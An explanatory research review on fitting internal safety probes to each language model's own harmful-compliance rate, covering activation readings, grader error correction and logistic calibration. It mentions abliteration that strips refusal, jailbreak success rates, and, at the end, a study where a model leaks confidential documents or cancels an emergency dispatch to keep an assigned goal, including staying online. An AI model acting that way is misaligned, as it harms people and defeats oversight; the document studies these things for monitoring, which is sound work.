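# Anchoring internal safety indicators to each model's own behavior

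## Internal readings and why their raw values cannot be compared

A language model computes long lists of numbers before it replies to a prompt, and some of those numbers vary with safety-relevant features of the prompt, such as whether it asks for something harmful. An internal safety indicator is a single number that researchers compute from these lists, for instance to measure how strongly a model represents a request as dangerous. The indicator can rank requests within one model by how alarming they are, but the same raw value means different things in different models. Anchoring is one proposed remedy, in which researchers fit the indicator, separately in each model, to how often that model gives real help with harmful requests, and then compare the fitted results. No single paper introduced anchoring as a complete method, and the evidence for it comes from separate tests of its parts.

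Developers want to compare internal readings across models mainly because models keep growing more capable. A more capable model can do more damage when it complies with a harmful request, so a developer with two successive models wants to know whether safety has kept up with ability. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that rising capabilities call for stronger defenses against misuse, and their work on internal signals informed defenses that Google now runs in its Gemini models. Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that a developer can train a model to refuse the requests in a well-known test while it still complies with new ones. Behavioral tests alone can miss this kind of weakness. An internal indicator might expose it, but only if its values mean the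 same thing in both models.

### From a prompt to a reading

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer is one stage of the calculation and has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. One run of the prompt through the stack is a forward pass, and it ends in a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, the model repeats the process for each token it adds.

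A list of activations is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a line in that space along which two kinds of input differ. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. Messenger used sixteen pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home, so that the subtraction would cancel most of what the two prompts share. The reading for a new request is its position along the direction. Suppose a tiny model has three activations, 2, −1 and 4, and the direction is 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The reading is the sum of the products of matching entries, 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4.

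A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. A linear probe has the same form as the sum above, plus a constant. The user of a probe picks a threshold and treats every request that scores above it as harmful. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) took readings at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the fixed formatting that follows it and opens the model's turn. At both positions the model has processed the whole request but written none of its reply, so a reading needs only a single forward pass. A behavioral test of the same request needs one further step for every token of the reply, which for a long answer means several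 hundred steps, as Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Silent Alarm*. A grader must then judge the text.

A refusal is a reply that withholds the harmful content, as when a model asked for a bomb recipe writes that it cannot help. Harmful compliance is a reply that gives real help with the request, such as working steps for the bomb, even if it includes a warning. The grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) use the same distinction, so a partial answer with harmful details counts as compliance and a redirection to lawful alternatives counts as refusal. Borderline replies make grading difficult.

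The other two terms describe how well a signal detects something. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A harm signal with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one 90% of the time; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a signal flags at a given threshold. For example, a filter that flags 3 of 100 innocent questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, has a false-alarm rate of 3%. A filter on real traffic has to operate at a low false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection there. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary AUROC with a version that covers only false-alarm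 rates between 0.1% and 10%.

### Why raw readings have no common unit

Models differ in width (the number of activations each layer outputs), depth and training. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers models with 32, 62 and 80 layers, so layer 20 is past the middle of the 32-layer model but a quarter of the way through the 80-layer one. The activations within a layer also have no standard order, so the five-hundredth activation in one model does not correspond to the five-hundredth in another.

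Two models with the same shape and identical outputs can still have different internal readings. Consider a toy network with one hidden unit, which multiplies its input by 2 and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The next layer multiplies the hidden value by 3, so an input of 1 gives a hidden value of 2 and an output of 6. Multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten changes them to 20 and 0.3. The same input now gives a hidden value of 20, but the output is still 6. The two networks' outputs match for every input, because multiplying a number by ten before applying ReLU also multiplies the result by ten. A threshold of 5 on the hidden value would therefore flag an input of 1 in the second network but not in the first.

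*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the general rule for any two adjacent layers of a ReLU network. Factors other than ten also work, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives each hidden unit its own positive factor without changing the function. Uneven factors change both the scale of the reading and the direction obtained by subtracting averages, because the units with large factors come to dominate that direction.

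The toy case proves only that scale can be arbitrary, since language models have more complicated layers, but measurements show that their scales do vary greatly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed the variance of individual activations among texts of the same kind, at about the same relative depth in each model. The average was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. Taking square roots, a typical activation differs from its mean by about 0.1 in LLaMA and 60 to 85 in Gemma, so a raw reading of 5 would be enormous in the first model and negligible in the second. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds that the scale also changes with depth inside one model. A few very large activations can also swamp all the others. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*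 (2026), a raw measure of the angle between two models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single pair of models, depending on which part of the data was used.

Unequal units can produce a false trend in the comparison that matters most, between smaller and larger models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found an example in steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations to change the output. In raw units, the effect of steering grew steadily across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and looked like an ability that emerges with size. But the size of the added direction ranged from 12% to 27% of the overall size of the activations, depending on the model. When Wu and colleagues made it a fixed fraction of that overall size and chose the layer and strength on separate examples, they found no significant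 trend, though their data do not exclude a moderate one. The apparent growth also depended on how they measured the output and on the use of one fixed layer and strength for all models. Correcting the units, the output measure or the fixed layer and strength was enough on its own to remove it.

### A common unit without a common meaning

The obvious fix is to state each reading in units of the model's own ordinary variation. This means running a set of harmless prompts, then subtracting the mean of their readings from each new reading and dividing by their standard deviation. If harmless prompts average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in model A, a reading of 0.5 becomes 2. If they average 150 with a standard deviation of 70 in model B, a reading of 290 also becomes 2. In the toy network, this scaling cancels the factor of ten. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) applies similar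 scaling to single neurons of a code model, where a score of 2 means a response two ordinary spreads above what the word alone would produce. Wilam keeps the raw figures as well, because the ordinary spread shifts during training, which can change a standardized score even when the response stays the same. The score also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Innocent questions in alarming words tend to spread the readings more widely than cooking questions do, so the same harmful request will score lower against them.

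The repaired number measures distance from harmless prompts, but not how the model responds at that distance. At two standard deviations, model A may refuse nearly always while model B still complies with most requests, because the layers after the point of measurement convert activations into words differently in each model. Two sets of measurements show gaps of this kind between whole models.

| Source | Model | Internal measure | Harmful compliance rate |
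|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | gemma-2-9b-it | separation 4.66 | 5% |
| Messenger | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | separation 4.55 | 57% |
| Messenger | gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | separation 4.54 | 100% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | AUROC 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AUROC 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-SafeRL-4B | AUROC 0.976 | 34.5% |

Separation is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless reading, measured in standard deviations. An abliterated model is one whose weights have been edited to remove refusal. Messenger's figures are rough because each separation is based on only sixteen prompt pairs and each compliance rate on only twenty harmful requests. Resampling the pairs gives a range of 2.9 to 7.2 for the first separation. Still, the two Gemma versions had almost the same separation at every layer in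 Messenger's sweep, and chance in which twenty requests were chosen cannot plausibly explain the difference between 5% and 100% compliance.

The AUROC rows show that even a measure without a unit has the same limitation. An AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so rescaling them all uniformly doesn't change it, which is partly why Prosvirnin and colleagues chose it. Their signal counts safety-related words among those that a model's activations make most readily available before it replies. The signal ranks harmful above harmless requests about equally well in three models, yet the models differ in how often they comply. The compliance rate in the last row may be too high, because Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that their grader mistook SafeRL's long, safe alternatives for harmful answers. Even without that row, compliance differs threefold between Gemma and Qwen3-8B at practically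 the same AUROC.

### Matching representations or anchoring each reading

One approach is to match the models' representations. Researchers run the same neutral text through both models and fit a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. They can then use the map to transfer a probe between the models, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) demonstrated for small models of one family. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between three families, and the probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lets several layers of one model correspond to several of the other. These methods assume that both models represent the same concept, along directions that the map can pair up. The evidence for that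 assumption is mixed. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports partial agreement between models, at 0.33–0.45 in the middle layers and about 0.65 in the last, on a scale where unrelated models would score zero. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the decision to refuse depends on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3 but draws on broader moral content in Llama, although only the OLMo-3 result rests on a full causal test. Even a perfect match would not solve the problem shown in the table, because two models can share a concept and act on it differently.

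Anchoring relates each model's readings to that model's own behavior, without matching representations between models. Researchers give models A and B the same set of harmful requests and record the reading and the outcome for each request. For each model, they then fit a curve that converts a reading into a probability of harmful compliance. The reading of 0.5 in model A might correspond to a 4% chance of harmful compliance and the reading of 290 in model B to a 60% chance, although both are two standard deviations above the harmless average. The two percentages have the same unit, whatever the width, depth or scale of the models. In the toy network, making the readings ten times larger would make the curve ten times wider and leave the probabilities unchanged. Anchoring also doesn't require the models to share a concept, because each model's signal only has to vary with that model's own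 behavior.

An indicator fitted to a model's behavior may be no better than the behavioral test used to fit it. If a researcher already knows how often each model complies, an indicator that reproduces those rates only saves computing time. *ObserverBench* (2026) therefore checks first whether the model's output is sufficient, and considers claims for an internal safety signal only if it is not. Mishra and colleagues give a reason for this check. Across fifteen models, the signal just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, but the gain tracked each model's own decision to refuse. Such a signal will fit behavior well but will tend to fail on the same requests as the behavior, especially those the model is entirely willing to answer.

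## Measuring the behavior that serves as the anchor

Any systematic error in measuring a model's behavior carries over to an indicator fitted to that measurement. To measure a harmful compliance rate, researchers choose a set of harmful requests, sample responses from the model, have a grader decide which responses give real help, and turn the grades into a percentage. The grader can be a rule, another model or a person. A different choice at any of these steps can make the percentage several times higher or lower, even though the model is the same.

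### Choosing the requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much wording alone can change the rate at which a model answers harmful requests. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared each one in three wordings that differed in how openly they stated the aim. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the 647 in one wording, 71 in another and 340 in the third, a range of 2% to 53%. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, answered between 27 and 482, depending on the wording. Two annotators each checked 100 sets of three wordings and judged that all three made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively.

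The measured rate also depends on the mix of subjects. With the wording that drew the most answers, Gemma answered 37% of the requests about sexual content and 69% of those about fraud, so a collection with more fraud requests would produce a higher rate. A collection can also lose requests on particular subjects. Karne started from 714 requests and lost 29, mostly on biological topics, because the language model used to reword them refused. The rate for the remaining requests doesn't measure the tested model's behavior on those 29.

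Some collections include harmless requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that another research team wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. That team reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests at the first attempt, without any effort to get around their safeguards. One request asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline.

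Harmless requests mislabelled as harmful inflate the measured rate of harmful compliance and can also distort the fit. A working harm signal should be low for a harmless question, and the model should answer it. Each mislabelled request therefore adds a case where a low signal coincides with apparent harmful compliance, which makes the signal look like a better predictor of dangerous behavior than it is.

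### Sampling the responses

A language model normally picks each token at random according to computed probabilities, so it may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Mishra et al. and Prosvirnin et al. both did this and collected one reply per request. The result is reproducible, but it is only a yes or no, even for a request the model would comply with 40% of the time under random sampling.

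Karne drew eight random responses per request instead and counted a request as answered if at least one of them complied. If a single response complies with probability *q*, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one compliant response in *k* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *k* = 8, this is about 15% for *q* = 2% and 57% for *q* = 10%. This method therefore gives much higher rates than scoring a single response, and no fixed factor converts one rate into the other.

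Two models with the same single-response rate can differ under the eight-response rule. Suppose model A complies in 2% of its responses to each request, while model B always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest. Both comply in 2% of single responses, but the share of requests with at least one compliant response in eight is 15% for A and 2% for B. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reran an earlier experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, with 49 responses per request under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-response rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the at-least-once rate varied much more because the settings changed how the compliant responses were spread over the requests.

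The appropriate rate depends on the threat. The at-least-once rate suits a persistent attacker, who can ask many times and needs only one success. The single-response rate is the more natural target for anchoring, because the fitted curve is meant to convert a reading into the probability of harmful compliance. Eight graded responses are enough to calculate either rate.

Researchers also have to decide where to cut a reply off. Mishra and colleagues stopped at 256 tokens and Karne at 512, so the graded text can miss harmful detail that comes after a long preamble. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that measured success rates fall as replies get longer. They suspect that grading errors are the cause, since extra text at the end can hardly make a harmful answer harmless.

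### Grading the responses

The grader that takes the least compute is a list of refusal phrases. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on such a list and as an answer otherwise. To check this rule, they had a language model label 264 replies from three models to reworded harmful requests. Of the 135 replies the rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in words that were not on the list. The rule did better on the 129 replies it had counted as refusals, of which 101 were refusals. Most of the 28 errors came from one type of request, where models often apologised and then helped in part.

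Errors of this size would make an anchor unusable. Under the phrase rule, the median model refused 32% of the harmful requests in this set, so counting every other reply as harmful compliance would give a rate of 68%. If only about one in ten of those replies gives harmful help, as in the audit, the rate is closer to 7%. That estimate is rough because it applies results from three models to the median of fifteen and leaves out the partial help in apparent refusals. The audit also used a language model as the auditor, and a stricter or looser standard for partial answers would change the count of 13.

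A further audit by Mishra and colleagues found that the errors differ from model to model. It covered three of the fifteen models and checked replies whose labels disagreed with those of most other models, 20 labeled as refusals and 20 labeled as answers. Labels were most likely to be wrong on these requests, but these requests also determine how models compare. Most of the labels checked were wrong for two of the models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. OLMoE opened helpful answers with "As an AI", which the rule counted as a refusal, so the model looked safer than it was. Qwen2.5-3B refused by steering the user to another topic, which the rule counted as an answer, so the model looked more dangerous than it was. Mishra and colleagues left both out of the medians when they compared models.

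A trained scoring model can recognise more than fixed phrases, but it has its own biases. Prosvirnin and colleagues used the grader that comes with StrongREJECT, a public collection of forbidden requests. The grader, a small language model with extra training for the task, scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as harmful and measured refusals separately, by matching phrases at the start of each reply. Qwen3-4B refused 71% of the 313 requests and gave harmful replies to 5%. For Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, a version of the same model with additional safety training, the rates were 0% and 34.5%. On these figures, the additional safety training made the model about seven times as likely to give a harmful reply.

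Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute the result largely to the graders. SafeRL's training rewarded both safety and helpfulness and penalised unnecessary refusals, so the model learned to point out that a request is illegal and then suggest a lawful alternative. The phrase matcher did not count these replies as refusals. The scoring model gives its low scores to plain refusals, which SafeRL hardly ever wrote, and it also often marked sensible, useful answers to harmless requests as harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they treat the 0.345 as real harmful behavior by a model that recognises danger and answers anyway. Having people grade the roughly 108 replies behind the figure could settle which reading is right.

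Many recent studies use a large language model as the grader, given written instructions instead of training. Karne had Claude Opus 5 label each response as complied, refused or deflected, where a deflected response engages with the request but gives nothing the user could act on. Two people then labelled 300 of the responses without seeing Claude's labels. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.95 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but with Claude at only 0.60 and 0.63. The people and Claude agreed almost exactly on refusals, and most of their disagreements were over responses that Claude called deflected and the people called complied, so Karne's compliance counts are probably too low. Language models also decline to grade some harmful text. For Gemma, Karne passed such responses to a second model and labelled the rest by hand. For Qwen3-32B, Karne counted them as refusals,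 so the compliance counts for that model are lower bounds.

Human grading is the usual standard for checking other grading methods, but it is slow and needs a definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a bomb recipe as harmful even if it would not work, because the model had tried to comply. In one of Karne's checks, people instead judged whether the response was usable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a grader's accuracy is meaningless until researchers define precisely what counts as success.

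### How accurate current graders are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most pessimistic figures. It compares four widely used graders with 6,642 human labels on replies by four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many of the graders did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench grader was right 45% of the time for replies by Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for replies by Gemma-27B. Having the graders vote didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels.

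These figures overstate the error in an ordinary test, because people labelled only the replies that the StrongREJECT grader had already flagged. This filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to grade and make up most of a safe model's output. People judged 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, according to the paper's counts, although the percentages beside them appear to be swapped. If the counts are right, more than three quarters of the flags were false alarms.

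Agreement between people and graders can be much closer on other material. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, though these totals could hide errors in opposite directions that cancel out. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of harmful multi-turn conversations, found that agreement between people and a GPT grader was especially low for two of its five models, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer graders differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several language-model graders reply by reply and found only moderate correlation between them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) lists earlier audits that traced grader errors to reply style and to material unlike the grader's training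 data.

A grader's accuracy depends on how many replies are borderline and on how the tested models tend to write, so its accuracy in one study is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

### Why errors that differ between models do the most damage

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. If a model's true harmful compliance rate is *p*, the grader flags *Se* × *p* correctly and (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) by mistake, so the observed rate is

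observed = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*).

Suppose models A and B both comply harmfully in 10% of responses, and the grader flags 90% of those harmful responses for each model. Model A's other responses are plain refusals, which the grader marks as safe 98% of the time. Model B's other responses offer long, safe alternatives, which the grader marks as safe only 80% of the time.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B |
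|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 27% |

Models A and B are equally safe, but these grades make model B look two and a half times as dangerous. An indicator fitted to them would give model B a higher probability of harmful compliance at every comparable reading, and no one could detect the mistake from the internal signals.

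Grader errors distort a comparison less when their rates are the same for both models. If the grader's specificity were 0.80 for both, both would show 27%, and the comparison would be correct even though each number is wrong. With the same grader, true rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 27% and 34%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 because the formula multiplies every true difference by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 0.7 here.

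A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still bias a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues derive the same formula and apply it to two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and on which the grader is right 80% of the time. The observed rates are 46% and 60%. These rates imply that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. They also cite a real case in which researchers noticed that both a rule and a GPT-4 grader often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

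SafeRL may be another such case. If its true rate were the 4.8% that Prosvirnin and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B, and the grader's sensitivity were 0.90, a specificity of about 0.68 on SafeRL's replies would produce the observed 34.5%. That specificity is poor, but believable for a grader that often marks useful answers to harmless questions as harmful.

False alarms matter most for the safest models. If a model actually complies 1% of the time, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 gives an observed rate of 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged responses are harmless. Repeated sampling makes this worse. If a model never complies and the grader wrongly flags 2% of its responses independently, the chance of at least one flag in eight responses to a request is 1 − 0.98^8, so the model appears to answer about 15% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found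 that the reported success of an attack based on very many samples fell sharply after a correction for false alarms.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

*p* = (observed + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

For model A this is (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.88, or 10%. For model B it is (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, also 10%. The correction removes the false difference between the models, but it requires *Se* and *Sp* for each one, so people have to grade a sample of each model's responses. A single accuracy figure from the grader's original publication would not remove the difference.

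The sample has to be fairly large. If people identify 200 harmless responses from model A and the grader passes 98% of them, the 95% margin of error on the specificity is about 2 percentage points, and the corrected rate has roughly the same margin. That is tolerable for a rate of 10% but too large for a rate of 2%. Sensitivity is harder to estimate for a safe model, because a random sample of 500 responses at a 2% rate contains only about ten harmful ones. When a grader is close to guessing, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is close to zero and the correction becomes unreliable, because dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates.

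Having people grade some of the flagged responses and some of the unflagged ones is often more efficient. The true rate is then the observed rate times the harmful share of the flagged responses, plus the unflagged fraction times the harmful share of the unflagged responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first term. In the example above, 90 of model A's 108 flagged responses and 90 of model B's 270 are harmful, so this correction gives 9% for both. It removes the false alarms but ignores the harmful responses that the grader missed, so it is fair to both models only if the grader misses the same share of each model's harmful responses. It also requires human grades for each model.

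### Why published rates cannot serve as anchors

Taking each model's rate from an existing paper would be much less work than measuring it, but the published rates may not be comparable. Most papers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to get around the model's safeguards succeeds. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing such rates requires that they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that they estimate them validly. Published rates often fail the first condition, regardless of how responses are graded. One well-known comparison made a method with a rate of 89% appear far stronger than a rival with 31%, but the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries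 about 98% of the time.

Readers often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports, because papers define it ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Readers usually can't correct the figures afterwards either, unless the original researchers kept very detailed records. Anyone who wants to anchor several models therefore has to run all of them on the same requests, with the same sampling and the same definition of harm, check the grader separately on each model, and keep every response and its grade. The fit also requires those individual grades, which a published average doesn't provide.

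## Fitting the internal signal to behavior within one model

Researchers can fit a model's readings to its graded responses with standard statistics, separately for each model.

### The procedure

1. Fix the signal before looking at any grades, including the layer, the token position and the direction or probe. Run each request through the model once and record the reading, *z*.
2. Sample responses from the same model to the same requests and grade each one. Set *y* = 1 for harmful compliance and *y* = 0 for anything else.
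3. Split the requests at random into a fitting part and a test part. Keep all responses to a request, and all rewordings of it, in the same part.
4. Use the fitting part to estimate the curve that gives the probability of *y* = 1 at each value of *z*.
5. Compare the curve's probabilities with the grades in the test part.
6. Repeat the steps for the next model, with the same requests, the same split and the same grading rules.

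Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the same request can end up in both the fitting part and the test part. The test then partly repeats the fit, which makes the curve look more accurate than it is. Gao (2026) found in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that 207 of the 969 requests in the test part of a published refusal dataset also appeared in its training part.

A probe with thousands of weights, trained on only a few hundred requests, can often separate them perfectly by chance, and its scores on those requests are then far too confident. Researchers should therefore use three separate sets of requests, one to train the probe, one to fit the curve and one to test.

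*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) follows much of this procedure. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples. The paper trains a separate probe for each fine-tuned model and labels the data with that model's own responses, counting a response as harmful if a judge scores it 3 or higher. It tests the probes with five-fold cross-validation, keeping the share of harmful responses similar across folds. The result for each layer is an average AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks responses but not whether its probabilities are accurate.

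### The logistic curve

The usual choice for step 4 is logistic regression, with two constants for each model *m*:

P(*y* = 1) = *s*(*a*ₘ + *b*ₘ × *z*), where *s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The logistic function *s* turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The constant *a*ₘ sets the probability at a reading of zero, and *b*ₘ sets how fast the probability changes with the reading. Each extra unit of *z* multiplies the odds of harmful compliance (its probability divided by the probability of any other outcome) by e to the power *b*ₘ. The fitting program picks the two constants that make the observed grades most probable.

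If *z* measures how strongly a model registers harm, compliance should fall as *z* rises, so *b*ₘ should be negative. Suppose model A has *a* = −1 and *b* = −1.5, and model B has *a* = −3 and *b* = −0.5. Each model's readings are measured in standard deviations from its own average over the requests.

| Reading *z* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 12% |
| −1 | 62% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 27% | 4.7% |
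| +1 | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| +2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

A reading of −1 means a 62% chance of harmful compliance in A but only 7.6% in B. A's chance falls to 7.6% at a reading of +1. Each one-unit increase in *z* divides the odds by about 4.5 in A but only by about 1.6 in B, so the signal is much more informative about A's behavior than B's.

In an ordinary logistic fit, the average fitted probability equals the share of responses graded as harmful in the part of the data used for fitting, so grading errors carry over to the curve.

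Safe models are hard to fit because they give so few harmful responses. With 10 harmful responses in 500 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.7%, and the slope is usually even less certain. If the model never complies, the grades contain no information about the slope. If every request the model complied with has a lower reading than every request it refused, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate never converges. A penalty on large slopes solves this, but it also pulls *b*ₘ toward zero, so researchers should use the same penalty for every model and report it.

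### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of compliance never rises as the reading rises, so the fitted curve need not have the logistic curve's S-shape. It sorts the requests by reading and averages neighbours wherever compliance rises from one to the next. Suppose five equal groups of requests, ordered from the lowest readings to the highest, have compliance rates of 60%, 40%, 50%, 10% and 10%. The rise from 40% to 50% breaks the assumption, so both become 45%, and the fitted values are 60%, 45%, 45%, 10% and 10%.

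Isotonic regression suits a model that complies with a few percent of requests no matter how strong its internal harm signal is, because the fit can level off at 3%, while a falling logistic curve always approaches zero. But its steps also fit noise in small samples. It often gives probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% at the ends of the range, and it has no principled way to assign a probability to a reading outside that range. With a few hundred graded requests, the logistic curve is the safer default. Plotting the isotonic fit beside it is still useful, because a large gap suggests that the S-shape is wrong.

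### What to report

AUROC on the test part measures how well the signal ranks the responses. The logistic curve either keeps the order of the readings or reverses it, so fitting can't improve a signal that ranks responses badly.

A calibration curve shows whether the fitted probabilities are accurate. Researchers group the test requests by fitted probability and compare each group's average with the share that ended in harmful compliance. If 200 requests have fitted probabilities near 20%, about 40 should end that way, and a count of 60 would mean that the fitted probabilities are too low in this range. Anchoring depends on this check more than on AUROC, which can stay the same even when the probabilities are wrong. For example, halving correct probabilities would make them all too low but leave the AUROC unchanged.

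The Brier score measures both properties with one number. It is the average squared difference between the fitted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. Its size depends heavily on how often the model complies. For a model that complies in 10% of responses, predicting 10% every time gives 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A fitted curve that scores 0.08 has a low error, but it is only 11% lower than the error of that constant guess. For a model that complies 2% of the time, the constant guess already scores about 0.02. Researchers should therefore report the improvement over the constant guess alongside the raw score.

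The remaining figure is the gain over a classifier that sees only the request's text, trained and tested on the same requests and grades. It is needed to tell whether the signal adds anything to the words of the request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that the size of the gain depends on the test set, using probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts. On XSTest, where alarming words occur in both kinds of prompt, the probes of four models beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On OR-Bench, which pairs toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, the gain ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

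Gao points out that an ideal classifier given the full input could predict behavior at least as well as any probe, because a model's activations are determined by its input and its fixed weights. Such a gain therefore shows only that the information was easier to extract from the activations than from the text with one particular classifier. A stronger text classifier might close the gap.

### A fit to harmful actions

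Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, fitted a signal to what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct does when it can keep an assigned goal only by causing harm. They paired 14 goals, ranging from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, with 18 harmful acts, such as leaking confidential documents and cancelling an emergency dispatch. This gave 252 conflicts. The findings apply only to this model.

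The signal comes from a forced-choice prompt that describes the two outcomes as options A and B and asks for a single letter. Before the model answers, the researchers read the scores it assigns to both letters and subtract the refusal score from the harm score. This difference, *d*, gives the probability that the model picks the harmful option, *w* = *s*(*d* / 0.7), where 0.7 is the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is. Because the signal is an output probability and not a hidden-layer probe, the study shows how a fit to behavior works but provides no evidence about what hidden activations can predict.

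Right after the choice, with the letter still in the transcript, the model is told to act and must call either a tool that carries out the harm or one that declines. A fixed rule classifies the behavior by checking which tool the model called, which avoids most of the problems with graders.

A harmful action can follow either letter. If *q*₀ is the probability of harmful action after the refusing letter and *q*₁ the probability after the harmful letter, then

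P(harmful action) = (1 − *w*) × *q*₀ + *w* × *q*₁.

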